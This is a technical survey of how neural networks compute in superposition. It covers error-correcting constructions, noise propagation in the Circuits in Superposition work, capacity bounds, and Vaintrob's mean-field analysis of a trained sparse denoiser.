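A network of width d can emulate circuits of width d^(1.5), up to logarithmic factors. For a circuit of width m with at most s values active in every layer, the full theorem gives a network of width about m^(2/3)s² with twice as many layers as the circuit. The circuit's depth can be any fixed power of m, because each correction brings the errors back to the same level. The result holds for all but a negligible fraction of the inputs that keep the circuit within the limit of s active values per layer.

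Shi and colleagues describe the argument as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. Parts of the appendix are unfinished, and the proof of one lemma contains a reminder to check whether an inequality applies. The scaling of Eᵢ and the count of collisions are easy to verify separately, but the split into balanced groups depends on an induction that the paper mentions but doesn't give. Apollo Research later extended the idea from logical gates to small networks, and then corrected some of the mathematics.

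### The same errors as terms in an expansion

The table places each error in an expansion in two small quantities from the construction. The first is the overlap between feature directions, which causes the reading errors. The second is the connection probability p, which determines how often several features connect to the same neuron.

| Error | Typical size | Place in an expansion | How the paper treats it |
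|---|---|---|---|
| One extra feature at a pair's neurons | sp | first order in p | bounds the worst output |
| Two extra features at one neuron | s²p²/2 | second order in p | bounds the worst output |
| Error in reading one feature | √(s/d) | first order in the overlap | assumes a limit ε |
| Sum of reading errors, Eᵢ | ε√n | first order in the overlap; its variance comes from k = k′ | high-probability bound |
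| Collision of three features | s^(3/2)/d^(1/2) neurons | third order in p | high-probability count, then worst-case placement |
| Wrong rounding because of Eᵢ | depends on the tail of Eᵢ | absent at every order | shows that it is very unlikely |

The variance of Eᵢ is the closest thing in the paper to a diagram calculation. One could draw two copies of Eᵢ, each with one line from an active feature to a feature k that neuron i reads and another from k to the neuron. Averaging over the random signs joins the two copies wherever they pass through the same k. The same rule paired the factors of x⁴. The fourth power of Eᵢ again has three pairings, plus a correction for terms in which all four indices are equal.

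Collisions also come from a repeated index, in this case the neuron. They differ from the loops in the small model, which added up to about 10. The correction layer prevents such a build-up by giving a random sign to any signal that returns through another feature. Sparse connections keep the remaining coincidences rare.

An expansion misses the effect of rounding, as it does the threshold in the small model. The rounding function is flat near every whole number, so one has to calculate the tail of Eᵢ separately.

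### Bounds and series

For a given input in the example with a million neurons, Eᵢ is almost exactly Gaussian because it is a sum of about 1,000 terms with random signs. Its excess kurtosis is only about 0.003. In the small model it was 3/s, but here the 1,000 features that the neuron reads take the place of s. Most of these features are absent and contribute only errors. The limit of 1/3 is 5.3 standard deviations away, and the Gaussian estimate gives 0.14 wrongly rounded neurons per input. The expansion works well here, since adding the kurtosis correction raises this estimate only to 0.15.

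A concentration inequality gives a much weaker result at this size. Hänni and colleagues use a coarse form of Bernstein's inequality and note that the simpler Azuma–Hoeffding inequality would also do. For n terms with random signs and no term larger than M, the latter says that

P(|Eᵢ| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2nM²)).

The largest error among two million readings is probably about 0.01. With n = 1,000 and t = 1/3, the right-hand side is more than 1, so the inequality gives no information. Using the actual squares of the errors instead of their maximum gives an upper bound of about two wrongly rounded neurons per input, compared with the estimate of 0.14.

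But the inequality holds for every n and doesn't require Eᵢ to be close to Gaussian. It also bounds the chance of crossing the rounding threshold, which the expansion leaves out. If this chance is small enough, we can sum it over all neurons and features to show that the whole layer is correct. The paper's results hold "outside negligible probability", meaning that the chance of failure eventually falls faster than any fixed power of 1/m. The sum of polynomially many such chances in m is still negligible, so the argument can continue through many layers.

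The randomness in these statements comes from the network's weights. For any one input, even one an adversary picks in advance, almost every draw of the weights works. An adversary who picks the input after seeing the weights is harder to guard against, because a single draw then has to work for all inputs. For fixed s there are at most about m^s inputs, so the failure probabilities still add up to a negligible total, and some draw works for every input. This is the kind of worst-case guarantee Greenspan and colleagues hoped for, although it applies to a network that someone designed.

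The guarantee is hard to meet at realistic sizes. Choosing four features out of two million gives about 7 × 10²³ inputs, so this argument requires a failure probability below about 10⁻²⁴ for each input. The estimate of 0.14 wrong neurons per input is far too high. A much wider network could meet the requirement, because Eᵢ shrinks as d^(−1/4) if the number of features grows in proportion to the width. The necessary width can't be calculated from the paper's results, because the constants and powers of log m are unspecified.

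A series is better than a bound for such questions because it gives typical errors with their numerical factors and shows which ones are systematic. In the first construction, for example, a pair with one active feature reads too high by (s − 1)p on average, which one could correct for if s were known. A bound on the size of the error doesn't show its direction or how the errors of different features are correlated. Those correlations could matter when a later layer combines the features.

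The drawback, as in the quartic example, is that a few terms of a series do not bound the rest, and summing whole families of diagrams does not fix this. For interacting particles, *Counting Feynman diagrams via many-body relations* (2018) finds that the number of diagrams captured by the usual methods grows only exponentially, while the total number grows factorially.

In mathematical physics, *The g-2 in the neutral Electroweak model with cutoff* (2025) notes that a diagram's size is practically impossible to estimate in advance with standard perturbation theory. The paper instead uses a non-perturbative method that bounds every diagram in its model without writing any of them out. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* identifies a related weakness of heuristic estimates, which can fail to settle on a reasonable value if someone cherry-picks the corrections.

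*Fourier Analysis of Iterative Algorithms* (2024) uses diagrams to prove results about algorithms that repeatedly apply a random matrix and simple nonlinear functions. For a fixed number of steps, it classifies the diagrams by how they behave as the matrix grows and proves that the tree-shaped ones, which have no loops, give the correct limit. Doing the same for the correction layer would require a way to handle the rounding.

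## How interference accumulates over many layers

Hänni and colleagues' error-correction layer works only if every correct value is a whole number. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, dropped that restriction and asked how many small networks of any kind fit into one large network if only a few of them run at once. Their estimate of single-layer noise was sound, but they made a mistake about how noise passes from one layer to the next. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in Superposition 2*, changed the construction and calculated the noise layer by layer.

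Here a circuit is a small network with c neurons in each layer. The large network has d neurons per layer and contains T circuits, of which s are active on any one input. When Tc is larger than d, the circuits together have more neurons per layer than the large network does, so they have to share its neurons.

### Fitting the circuits in

In the 2025 construction, each layer works as follows:

1. Divide the d neurons into c blocks, one for each neuron of a circuit.
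2. Give every circuit r neurons in each block, so that any two circuits share at most one of them.
3. Write a circuit neuron's value to all r of its copies, and read it back by averaging them.
4. Reshuffle the assignment at the next layer, so that circuits do not keep the same neighbours.

If two circuits share a neuron, each picks up 1/r of the other's value, and otherwise it picks up nothing. The chance of sharing is about r²c/d, so the mean squared overlap is c/d, regardless of r. This is the 1/d result for random directions, with d replaced by the block size d/c.

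The large network's weight matrix is the sum of all T circuits' weights, each mapped to the right neurons. An inactive circuit's activations are zero, but its weights remain in the matrix and act on any noise that reaches them. This is why computing in superposition is noisier than storing features.

### Sources of noise

Linsefors and Bushnaq split the error into three parts. The first is overlap error, which occurs when the correct signal of active circuits leaks into other circuits. If s circuits are active and the mean squared overlap is c/d, the typical overlap error is √(sc/d) in an inactive circuit and √((s − 1)c/d) in an active one, because an active circuit receives interference only from the other s − 1.

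The second is propagation error, which comes from errors in the previous layer. Each of the roughly T inactive circuits carries noise of variance sc/d, and passes a fraction c/d of that variance to an active circuit. The total is

T × (sc/d) × (c/d) = sTc²/d².

Each layer adds the same amount of noise again, and an active circuit cannot remove it. After l layers the typical error is therefore √((l − 1)sTc²/d²). The factor is l − 1 because the first layer has no earlier errors to pass on, so an experiment with a single layer of computation would miss the largest source of noise.

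The third part arises when interference wrongly switches a ReLU on or off. Linsefors and Bushnaq show that it adds nothing to the total, because the other two estimates already assume that every neuron in an active circuit lets noise through. This argument covers only neurons in active circuits, and for all other neurons they assume that the noise is too weak to switch them on.

### The mistake in the first version

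Bushnaq and Mendel used a network with a residual stream, a set of running values that each layer reads from and adds to. They gave each circuit a random subspace of the stream and found two kinds of interference. Read-in interference occurs because the subspaces overlap, so a circuit with no input still receives something. Read-out interference occurs when two active circuits share a neuron and it misfires. They dealt with misfires by giving each circuit neuron about log d copies, and concluded that read-in interference dominates. If the stream and the layers both have width d, their formula for read-in interference is √(sTc²/d²) times a logarithmic factor and the size of the circuits' weights and activations.

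The argument was an induction over layers. At each layer, a circuit receives its correct input, some interference from other active circuits, and any error from the previous layer. The error analysis covered the interference but not the inherited error. A commenter got the same noise for one layer but found that it grew too much from layer to layer. The post now begins with a correction note from August 2025.

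The new version has no residual stream and assigns circuits small sets of neurons instead of random subspaces. Linsefors and Bushnaq say that the results extend to residual streams, but only with a different embedding from the original. The correction did not change the main conclusion from 2024, which is that the number of circuits that fit depends on their total number of weights, not their number of neurons.

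### An example with 557 circuits

Suppose a network with d = 1,000 neurons per layer has T = 557 circuits of width c = 4, one of which is active. Together, the circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, a little over twice as many as the network. The overlap error in an inactive circuit is √0.004, or about 0.06. Each layer from the second onwards adds 557 × 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.0089 to the variance in the active circuit.

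Without suppression, noise would pass freely among all the circuits, and the typical error would grow by a factor of √(Tc/d) = 1.49 per layer. The table compares the two cases for a signal of size 1.

| Layer | Error in the active circuit, with suppression | Error without suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 127 |

With suppression, the error would not reach the size of the signal until about layer 113. The ratio Tc/d corresponds to m/d in the small model of interference.

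The ratio Tc²/d², here 0.0089, is also the share of the network's weights that the circuits would fill if they could be packed perfectly, since the circuits have Tc² weights per layer and the network has d².

### What stops the growth

The suppression comes from the flat part of the ReLU. Neurons that belong only to inactive circuits output exactly zero as long as their inputs stay below zero, so noise can enter the next layer only through the few neurons that active circuits are using. Noise builds up in the active circuits, but an inactive circuit's error at each layer comes from new overlap, not from its own error in earlier layers.

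For this to work, a circuit must output zero when its input is slightly different from zero, and many useful functions don't do this. For example, rotating a small vector gives an equally small vector, not zero. *Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up that tests the construction on rotations, solves this with an on-indicator, an extra value that is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if not. The indicator needs two ReLUs, since a single one would double any small error at each layer. Two of each circuit's four neurons are therefore used only to suppress noise. The number of circuits that fit is proportional to 1/c², where c is the width of each circuit, so doubling the width from two to four reduces that number by a factor of four.

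The construction also needs sparse connections. *Circuits in Superposition 2* predicts that each circuit in a real network will use only a small subset of the neurons, because any connection that carries signal also carries noise. *Compressed Computation* (2025) observes that theoretical constructions generally rely on sparse weights for this reason. Linsefors has some preliminary evidence from training. Her toy networks with one layer of computation did not learn sparse connections, but they did once she added noise to the inputs to imitate a later layer. (Researchers disagree about whether some trained toy networks compute in superposition at all, and Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, argue against one well-known example.)

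A network with sparse connections can still have many active neurons. In GPT-2, about 20% of neurons are active at a time, far more than the construction would suggest. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that a pair of ReLUs can form a step that is flat on both sides, so a network could also suppress noise with active neurons.

### How much capacity is left

For the average error to stay small, sTc²/d² must be small. Requiring every circuit to be accurate on every input is stricter. There are about T^s possible sets of active circuits, and the largest of n Gaussian errors is about √(2 ln n) times the typical one, which brings in another factor of s log T. The limit is then

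T ≈ d²/(s²c²),

up to logarithmic factors. The number of copies r must also be well above s, because an unlucky circuit may share a neuron with every active one and receive an error of s/r.

If the network only had to store the circuits' values, the limit would be about exp(d/(8sc))/c. For d = 1,000, c = 4 and s = 1, this limit is 9 × 10¹², while the limit for computation is 62,500. The constants in both formulas are unreliable, but they don't affect the difference between exponential and quadratic growth.

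### A test of the formulas

*Rotations in Superposition* reports a test with 557 circuits in a network of width 1,000, the sizes used in the example above. The weights were set by hand. Each circuit rotates its own two-dimensional vector five times, by an angle chosen at random for that circuit, with r = 6 copies of each neuron. The paper also refines the error formula, which now gives an added variance of 0.0076 per layer when one circuit is active.

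The formula gives a mean squared error of 0.03 after the fifth rotation, but the measured error was at least 1. At an error of 1, a circuit does no better than guessing the average answer. With two or three active circuits, the average circuit's error stayed below 1 only for the first three rotations. With three active, at least one circuit failed on some input at the first rotation.

The predictions were mostly good while errors were small. Then noise began to switch on neurons that should have been off, which let in more noise and switched on more neurons. The paper calls this a "seizure", a term that came from a reader, and suggests that it starts in the on-indicators of inactive circuits.

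By a rough estimate, the noise in each neuron of the large network is close to the 0.25 error that the indicators tolerate. The typical error in a single inactive circuit is only 0.06, but each neuron serves about 13 circuits, and their noise adds up before the ReLU is applied. The sum is typically √13 × 0.06, or about 0.22. If it is Gaussian, more than a tenth of the idle neurons meant to detect an active circuit will switch on by mistake. Averaging over six copies cannot prevent this, because the averaging happens after the ReLU.

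In reply to a reader, one author said that the framework works when T(c/d)² is below 0.004, but that this allows little superposition in networks small enough for a laptop. At width 1,000 with c = 4, the condition allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing. At width 10,000 it allows 25,000, ten times the number that would fit without sharing.

Error-correction layers could repair the on-indicators, but not the rotated vectors unless one limited the angles to a discrete set.

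### Upper and lower bounds

Adler and Shavit approached capacity from the other direction, asking how small a network could be. One of their tasks is to reorder m features in superposition. If the same architecture must be able to produce any ordering, each ordering needs its own parameter setting. A million features have 1,000,000! orderings, and specifying one takes about 18.5 million bits. Storing those bits in a single square matrix of 8-bit weights would require about 1,520 neurons.

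In general, the parameters must contain at least on the order of m log m bits, where m is the number of output features. With a fixed number of layers and a fixed number of bits per weight, the network therefore needs at least on the order of √(m log m) neurons. The same bound holds for computing m chosen pairwise ANDs. It holds for any activation function, and even if the network may be wrong on a fixed fraction, less than half, of the relevant inputs.

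Their construction uses about √m log m neurons and m log²m parameters. Its width exceeds the lower bound by a factor of only about √(log m), which is between four and five for a million features, ignoring constants. The method depends on how many outputs each input affects. An input that affects few outputs writes to a separate random set of neurons for each one, while an input that affects many has a single code that all its outputs share.

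In the reordering task, the noise at each neuron is of order m log²m/d². Making d a large enough multiple of √m log m keeps this noise below 1/4, and a few ReLU layers then turn every value into exactly 0 or 1. The next step starts without any error, so the network can chain any number of steps. But the basic construction allows only two active inputs. For s active inputs, the width grows by a factor of about s2^s log m, and at s = 10 the s2^s term alone is more than 10,000.

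The 2025 circuits construction is also close to the counting limit in its dependence on width. T circuits with c² weights per layer cannot carry more information than the network's d² weights, so Tc² cannot be much larger than d². The construction reaches this limit up to a factor of s² and logarithms. Its dependence on s is much weaker than that of Adler and Shavit's construction, although it tolerates noise that theirs removes. In practice the gap is large, since the test network broke down when the circuits' weights amounted to less than 1% of its own. The deep circuits of Hänni and colleagues need a width of about m^(2/3). For a million features, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √m, again before logarithms.

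Shi and colleagues point out that the lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in a family. A network that performs only one task may be smaller, so the bound does not directly limit what a particular trained network can compute.

If only one circuit is active at a time, a network can avoid noise altogether. *Ping pong computation in superposition* divides a layer into blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of them. The data moves back and forth between the two blocks through connections that hold the circuit's weights, while a large negative bias turns off all the other blocks. The author doubts any scheme that allows noise in intermediate layers, because networks can amplify small errors so strongly that the constants hidden in asymptotic formulas become very large. The results with the rotation circuits give some support to this objection, but the block construction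 does not directly extend to several circuits active at once.

### The noise as a series

None of these papers expresses the noise as a perturbation series. Linsefors and Bushnaq come closest, because they sort terms into leading and sub-leading by their size in a large network. Adler and Shavit only need a bound on the noise, since they remove it before it can spread.

One can nevertheless read the 2025 formulas as a series in powers of the overlap c/d. The overlap error in an inactive circuit is first order, with variance sc/d, and the propagation error is second order, with variance sTc²/d². The second-order variance is larger by a factor of Tc/d, which exceeds 1 whenever there is superposition, so powers of the overlap are the wrong way to order the terms, as in the small model.

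Noise that passes from one set of inactive circuits to another must go through a neuron that an active circuit has opened, which multiplies the noise's variance by about sTc²/d². This suppression factor is a better parameter, and repeated passes would form a geometric series with it as the ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.0089, so the first correction to the noise in inactive circuits is about 1%.

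Terms that are sub-leading in theory can still matter at realistic sizes. With two active circuits in the test network, the refined formula adds 0.076 to the variance per layer for propagation and 0.033 for direct overlap. Leaving out the overlap term would lose 30% of the total, because Tc/d is only about 2. But even with both terms, the formula does not predict the breakdown. No number of further terms in sTc²/d² would account for the neurons that switch on by mistake, as with false activations in the small model.

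Depth makes the conditions stricter even when no neuron switches on by mistake. To keep the error below e after l layers, lsTc²/d² must be less than e². Since superposition also requires Tc > d, each layer must have more than csl/e² neurons. For circuits of width 4 that run for 100 layers, with ten active and an error of about 0.3, each layer needs at least 40,000 neurons before superposition can fit in any extra circuits.

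Real networks may avoid this by using shallower circuits. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests that many of the circuits that recall memorised facts are shallow, and that facts with the same answer, such as two that end in "Paris", can share one circuit. Bushnaq adds that in his early attempts to split the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent pieces, he has rarely found more pieces than there are neurons in a layer. If that holds up, GPT-2 Small performs far fewer independent computations than the limit of T ≈ d²/(s²c²) allows, so fewer can interfere with one another.

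## Frozen noise in a trained sparse denoiser

Researchers chose the weights by hand in most of the networks described so far, so they show what is possible but not what training produces. In January 2026 Vaintrob published *A tale of three theories*, an informal post about a network he trained to remove noise from sparse features. He developed the theory partly with the physicist Zohar Ringel and ran the experiments with Lucas Teixeira. The post applies ideas from statistical field theory to features in superposition and compares its theory with trained weights, but it leaves out the theory's derivation and has no Feynman diagrams.

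### The task

Each input is a list of 3,072 features. Two or three of them are 1 and the rest are 0, with a little independent Gaussian noise added to every entry. The network has to return the clean list, which amounts to rounding each entry to the nearest whole number. This would be easy with a separate neuron for each feature, but the network has a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Hänni, Vaintrob and their co-authors had built a network for a similar task by hand in 2024, but did not ask whether training would produce one.

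Ordinary squared error is a poor training objective here because it favours answers near zero, as in the small model of interference. With random feature directions and two active features, the best linear readout multiplies every reading by 1/4, so an active feature reads as only 0.25. Vaintrob therefore rebalanced the loss to discourage such answers, but the post doesn't give the formula. One option would be to give the active and absent features equal total weight, which raises the best multiplier in this example to 0.998.

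The network has no biases, and its activation function is tanh(x)³. This function is bounded, smooth and odd, so reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. It is also very flat near zero: an input of 0.15 gives 0.003, while an input of 1.5 gives 0.74. Small errors therefore almost disappear at neurons that no active feature reaches, much as they do below the threshold of a ReLU. Vaintrob chose this unusual function and the range of sizes to simplify the theory.

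### Clusters of weights

Every feature and neuron share two weights. The encoder weight carries the feature into the neuron, and the decoder weight carries the neuron's output back to the feature. Vaintrob plotted each pair of weights as a dot, which gives about 3.1 million dots for the full network.

After training, most dots lie in a cluster around zero. The others lie in two smaller clusters in opposite corners of the plot, with encoder weights of about 1.5 or −1.5. So, to a first approximation, each feature is either connected to a given neuron or not. Vaintrob describes the weights by choosing a pattern that assigns +1, −1 or 0 to every pair of feature and neuron, multiplying it by 1.5, and finding the nearest minimum of the loss. This network usually has only one minimum near each pattern, so the pattern determines the exact weights.

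The post calls the pattern "frozen combinatorial signs", but the signs matter little. According to a footnote, all of a neuron's connections have the same sign. Because the activation function is odd, reversing every weight into and out of a neuron does not change what the network computes. One can therefore make all the signs positive, which leaves only a list of which features connect to which neurons. Hänni and colleagues' first construction for computing ANDs also connected features to neurons at random with equal positive weights.

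The post doesn't explain why the signs agree, but a likely reason is that opposite signs lose information. Suppose two active features share a neuron. If both have weight 1.5, the neuron's input is 3 and its output is 0.985, which can contribute to both features' outputs. If one weight is −1.5, the inputs cancel and the neuron contributes to neither. In the toy models of 2022, opposite directions were useful because a ReLU at the output removed negative interference. Here the output is linear, so negative interference is as harmful as positive.

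Vaintrob also trained a network with the same total number of weights but more neurons than features. Its weights took only five distinct values, apart from small numerical errors. With enough neurons for every feature, each neuron handles at most one feature, and features with the same number of neurons have the same weights. Five values would fit if each feature had one of two numbers of neurons, with a positive and a negative weight for each number, plus zero.

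In the network with superposition, the dots in each cluster are spread out and look almost random. Vaintrob attributes this spread to irregularity in the connection pattern, which disturbs the exact weights. The usual sources of randomness, a small sample and differences between features, don't explain it, because the training data were effectively unlimited and all features had the same statistics.

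### Frustration

Physicists call a system frustrated when no arrangement of its parts can satisfy all the interactions between them. The standard example is a triangular antiferromagnet. It has three spins that can each point up or down, and each pair has lower energy when its two spins are opposite. Once two spins are opposite, the third has to match one of them. Of the eight possible arrangements, six leave one pair unsatisfied and share the lowest energy, while the other two leave all three pairs unsatisfied. Mourrat (2025) describes a version in which people have to split into two groups, and one person wants to be with two others who want to be apart from each other.

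Four spins in a square can satisfy every neighbouring pair by alternating. A large square lattice has just two best arrangements, both checkerboards, whereas the number of best arrangements on a large triangular lattice grows exponentially with the number of spins, and most of them look disordered.

The same difficulty arises when features share neurons. If three features each connect to one of two neurons, and every pair does better on different neurons, two features must still share a neuron. This is the triangular antiferromagnet, with the choice of neuron in place of spin direction. In the trained network, the competing demands are harder to satisfy because a feature can use many neurons at once. Using more neurons averages out more of the noise but also makes the feature overlap with more of the others.

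Vaintrob reports that, in a simplified mean-field theory of this network, almost any random pattern of connections is close to optimal. Each feature connects to each neuron independently with some probability p, which the theory can predict, though the post doesn't give its value. If p were 1/32, each feature would connect to about 32 neurons and each neuron to about 96 features. Two features would share one neuron on average, but 37% of pairs would share none and 8% would share three or more. There would be roughly 2^630,000 typical patterns.

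An orderly pattern is still possible even though frustration rules out a perfect one. For example, one could divide the 1,024 neurons into 16 blocks of 64 and give each feature one neuron in every block. With a rule based on straight lines, which cross at most once, up to 4,096 features can be arranged so that no two share more than one neuron. The circuits construction of Linsefors and Bushnaq imposes the same limit. In a random pattern with equally many connections, about 2.6% of pairs of features would share two or more neurons, so overlaps are more even in the orderly pattern.

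The case for randomness therefore also depends on random patterns being almost as good as the best ones, and on training finding them because they are far more numerous. Vaintrob allows that hidden structure may make some minima slightly better, by less than the theory can resolve. He says that training finds something well described by a random pattern, based on random-graph measurements and on comparisons between the loss near a random pattern and the learned loss. The post gives no figures for these comparisons.

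### How the pattern moves the weights

The connection pattern forms early in training and the exact weights then settle around it, so one can treat the pattern as quenched disorder, or randomness that stays fixed. In physics, quenched disorder usually comes from outside the system, as with impurities in a semiconductor. In machine learning, the random choice of training examples plays the same role. Here the network produces the disorder itself during training, as iron does when it divides into magnetic domains.

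The post describes the effect on the weights in words. A single weight is enough to show the mechanism. Let δ be its distance from the centre of its cluster, and suppose that the loss near the centre is

L(δ) = kδ²/2 − gδ.

Here k is the curvature of the loss, and g is the force that the rest of the network exerts on the weight. The minimum is at δ = g/k. If every weight in a cluster had the same g, they would all move the same distance and stay together. This happens without superposition, where the connections are regular. With a random pattern of connections, some features share more neurons than others, so g differs from weight to weight and the cluster spreads out.

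If g is the sum of many small, independent contributions, the central limit theorem makes it nearly Gaussian, so the weights also have a Gaussian scatter. Vaintrob predicts such a scatter in a suitable limit of large networks. Physicists call the frozen forces pinning fields.

At the minimum, the loss is −g²/(2k), which does not depend on δ, so one can eliminate the continuous weight and keep an energy that depends only on the connection pattern. This is the renormalization view, which Vaintrob regards as equivalent to fixing the pattern and treating it as a background for the weights. The pattern and the weights also give a natural division between coarse and fine structure, which SAE features lack.

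Diagrams become useful if the loss is not exactly quadratic. Adding a term cδ³/3 changes the position of the minimum to

δ = g/k − cg²/k³ + ….

The second term corresponds to a diagram in which two lines, each ending in a factor of g, meet at a vertex. Averaging over the disorder joins the two ends. If g has mean zero, the term shifts the average weight by −c⟨g²⟩/k³. With k = 1, c = 0.5 and a typical force of 0.2, the weights scatter by about 0.2 and their centre moves by −0.02. Physicists use expansions of this type to study impurities in metals. The post compares its weight disturbances to such impurities but does not calculate an expansion.

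The word "noise" may be misleading, because the displacements are fixed and they lower the loss. Moving a weight back to its cluster's centre would raise the loss by g²/(2k), so the displacement is part of how the network compensates for interference. Greenspan and Vaintrob hoped in 2025 to subtract the noise from destructive interference, but this scatter is not a suitable target because removing it would make the network's answers worse.

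Vaintrob nevertheless considers irreducible noise good news for interpretability. In physical systems with such noise, structures at different scales tend to be more independent, and a researcher who knows the statistics of the noise can include them in an explanation. One could describe this network's weights with a connection probability, a few cluster centres and the size of the scatter. This would describe a typical trained network, but predicting the errors of a particular one would still require its actual connections.

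### Predictions and results

The table separates what the theory predicts from what the post reports about trained networks.

| | Theory | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster positions | predicted by an unpublished calculation | good agreement, according to Vaintrob |
| Connections | independent random choices are nearly optimal | a random pattern fits well, according to Vaintrob |
| Scatter in the central cluster | Gaussian | roughly Gaussian, but uneven |
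| Scatter in the outer clusters | Gaussian | further structure, perhaps two types of dot |
| Weights without superposition | a few exact values | five values |

The theory and the trained network differ most clearly in the outer clusters. Vaintrob gives two likely reasons, and both may apply. The theory may leave out some structure in the connection pattern, and the network may be too small for a theory of very large networks. It has only three times as many features as neurons, and he places it at "the very tail end" of the range where the theory should work.

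A small network could produce two types of dot if its connections were sparse enough. Suppose each feature used only five neurons, so each neuron served 15 features. For a given connection, the chance that one of the other 14 features on that neuron also shared a second neuron with the first feature would be about 20%. If a second shared neuron substantially changed the force on the weight, about a fifth of the dots would move away from the rest. The sum of forces would then depend on a few large contributions, and the central limit theorem would not yet apply. This explanation is only a guess, but one could test it by enlarging the network with the ratio of features to neurons held fixed and more neurons serving each feature. The two groups should merge if small size is the cause, but could remain separate if the theory has missed some structure.

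Retraining with the same connection pattern and small random changes to the starting weights could also test directly whether the scatter is frozen. If the pattern determines the minimum, each weight should return to the same value. Incomplete training could also produce a spread of weights, but the displacements would probably differ between runs. The post doesn't report such an experiment.

The Gaussian prediction concerns the distribution of weights within one network and does not imply that interference is Gaussian across inputs. When two features are active, the error in an absent feature comes only from its overlaps with those two, and at p = 1/32 each overlap is a small whole number of shared neurons. The post does not calculate how often such errors would make the network misread a feature, the quantity that a perturbation series missed in the small model with a threshold.

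### When two particles are needed

A mean-field theory works only if its answer is self-consistent, meaning that the components the average influence produces must add up to that same influence. Vaintrob and Greenspan, in *Mean field sequence* (2026), compare this to an economy. A single bakery depends on the economy and barely affects it, but the economy is made up of such businesses.

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested self-consistency on a separate, simpler network with two-dimensional inputs. After training the whole network, they kept its output fixed as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently of the others. The new neurons formed the same clover-shaped cloud of weights as the original neurons, and the network made from them had a very similar loss. When they used a different background, the new neurons did not match that background.

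This kind of mean-field theory starts from a trained network, unlike the expansions in 1/width around a Gaussian process. Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that corrections to the Gaussian process only help when the process already performs well, and that the process needs exponentially many examples to learn some functions that ordinary training learns easily. Their main example of the mean-field approach succeeding is a network that learned modular addition (addition on a clock face). Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel predicted the statistical distribution of its neurons and the amount of data at which it switches from memorising to generalising. The sparse denoiser fits the approach only "heuristically", as a small extension.

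In the denoiser with the tanh³ activation, the particles are the dots in the weight plot. Each dot is drawn independently from the same two-dimensional distribution, apart from the rule about signs. Vaintrob also trained a more conventional version with GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and a softmax loss, which treats the output as a probability distribution over features and compares it with the correct answer. The weights again formed blobs, but the dots were no longer independent. Dots in a small blob at the lower left were correlated with dots in a large cloud at the upper right.

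A theory of single dots cannot represent such a correlation. If two fair coins always land on opposite sides, a model that tosses them independently gets their relationship wrong half the time. Describing the denoiser therefore requires a joint distribution over two dots with two weights each, or four numbers in total. Vaintrob calls this a two-particle mean-field theory. It is still approximate, because the blobs had additional layers that it doesn't explain.

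The disorder also seems to depend on how many features there are. With 768 features and 512 neurons, a ratio of 1.5 compared with 3 in the main experiment, a network using GELU and softmax developed a sophisticated regular structure, which Vaintrob says he doesn't know how to model. So a network can have some superposition and still be considerably ordered, at least with this activation and loss.

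### Interference as a mass term

A commenter on the mean-field post asked whether the method could work when a network has little spare width and relies on superposition. Vaintrob replied that in the sparse denoiser, the components in superposition are "just independent theories" that interact through a mass term encoding the interference. This is close to the original idea of features as weakly interacting fields. A mass term is the quadratic term in an action, like the x² term that changed in the earlier example with two Gaussian variables.

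The reply contains no equation, but a simplified calculation shows how such a term could arise. When feature i is absent, the network should return 0 for it. Instead it returns b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + …, where aₖ is the output that the active features produce at neuron k and bₖ is the decoder weight from that neuron to feature i. If these outputs vary independently around zero with variance v, the average squared error is

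v(b₁² + b₂² + …).

This is a quadratic penalty on feature i's own weights. All the other features enter through the single number v, so one can solve for each feature separately and then choose v to be consistent with the solutions. The theory is simple because it assumes independence. In the real network, however, two features that share several neurons produce correlated errors, and the frozen pattern determines which pairs share them.

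Vaintrob added that a network with small width is outside the usual mean-field setting, and that the theory needs heavy modification for such networks. In the usual setting, he estimates that N sampled neurons reproduce the ideal output to within about log(N)/√N on almost all inputs. For 1,024 neurons, the error would be about 22%, or 3% without the logarithm. But each feature has fewer neurons available than the full width. With 32 neurons per feature, the error is about 18% even without the logarithm.

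In a later post, *Generalization and infinite width* (2026), Vaintrob discusses a second way features or circuits can influence one another. Training often includes regularization, a penalty on the total size of the weights. When many circuits share a limited total, each has smaller weights than it would alone, as if the penalty were stronger. This could put every circuit in the mean-field regime, even when the network as a whole has the weak regularization that normally leads to a Gaussian process.

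He conjectures that a large network might consist of many simple circuits that interact mainly through such shared resources, with the network's width effectively infinite for each circuit. He calls this picture a cartoon and expects exceptions, such as circuits that depend on a few specialised neurons. Mean-field theory needs many interchangeable neurons for each role, and superposition makes this requirement harder to meet.

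The January post expressed a hope of writing a more formal paper during 2026. According to the later post, the sparse denoiser "can be fully worked out", but the complete analysis was not yet published. That analysis should combine mean-field and Gaussian-process behaviour, and Vaintrob connects it to his colleague Nischal Mainali's work on two-particle theories. Until it appears, nobody else can check the theory's derivation of p, the cluster centres or the size of the scatter.

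The experiments so far also use features that are all equally common and important, so the average influence on each one is the same. Vaintrob wants to study features with different sizes, noise levels and correlations, as well as networks with more layers. He has tried a few mixtures of feature types, but has not found one that works well both in experiments and in theory.

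## Tests of whether interference is weak and random

Features in a language model differ in frequency and often occur together, unlike those in Vaintrob's denoiser. Treating their interference as a weak random field assumes that it is small, that it is roughly independent from feature to feature, and that its average effect is what matters. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, mostly in small models and often for other reasons.

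### Connections that come from overlap

Suppose a layer stores the features "dog" and "French", and the feature "pet" in the next layer reads "dog". If the directions for "French" and "dog" have an overlap of 0.1, the weights also connect "French" to "pet" at a tenth of the strength. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, calls such connections interference weights.

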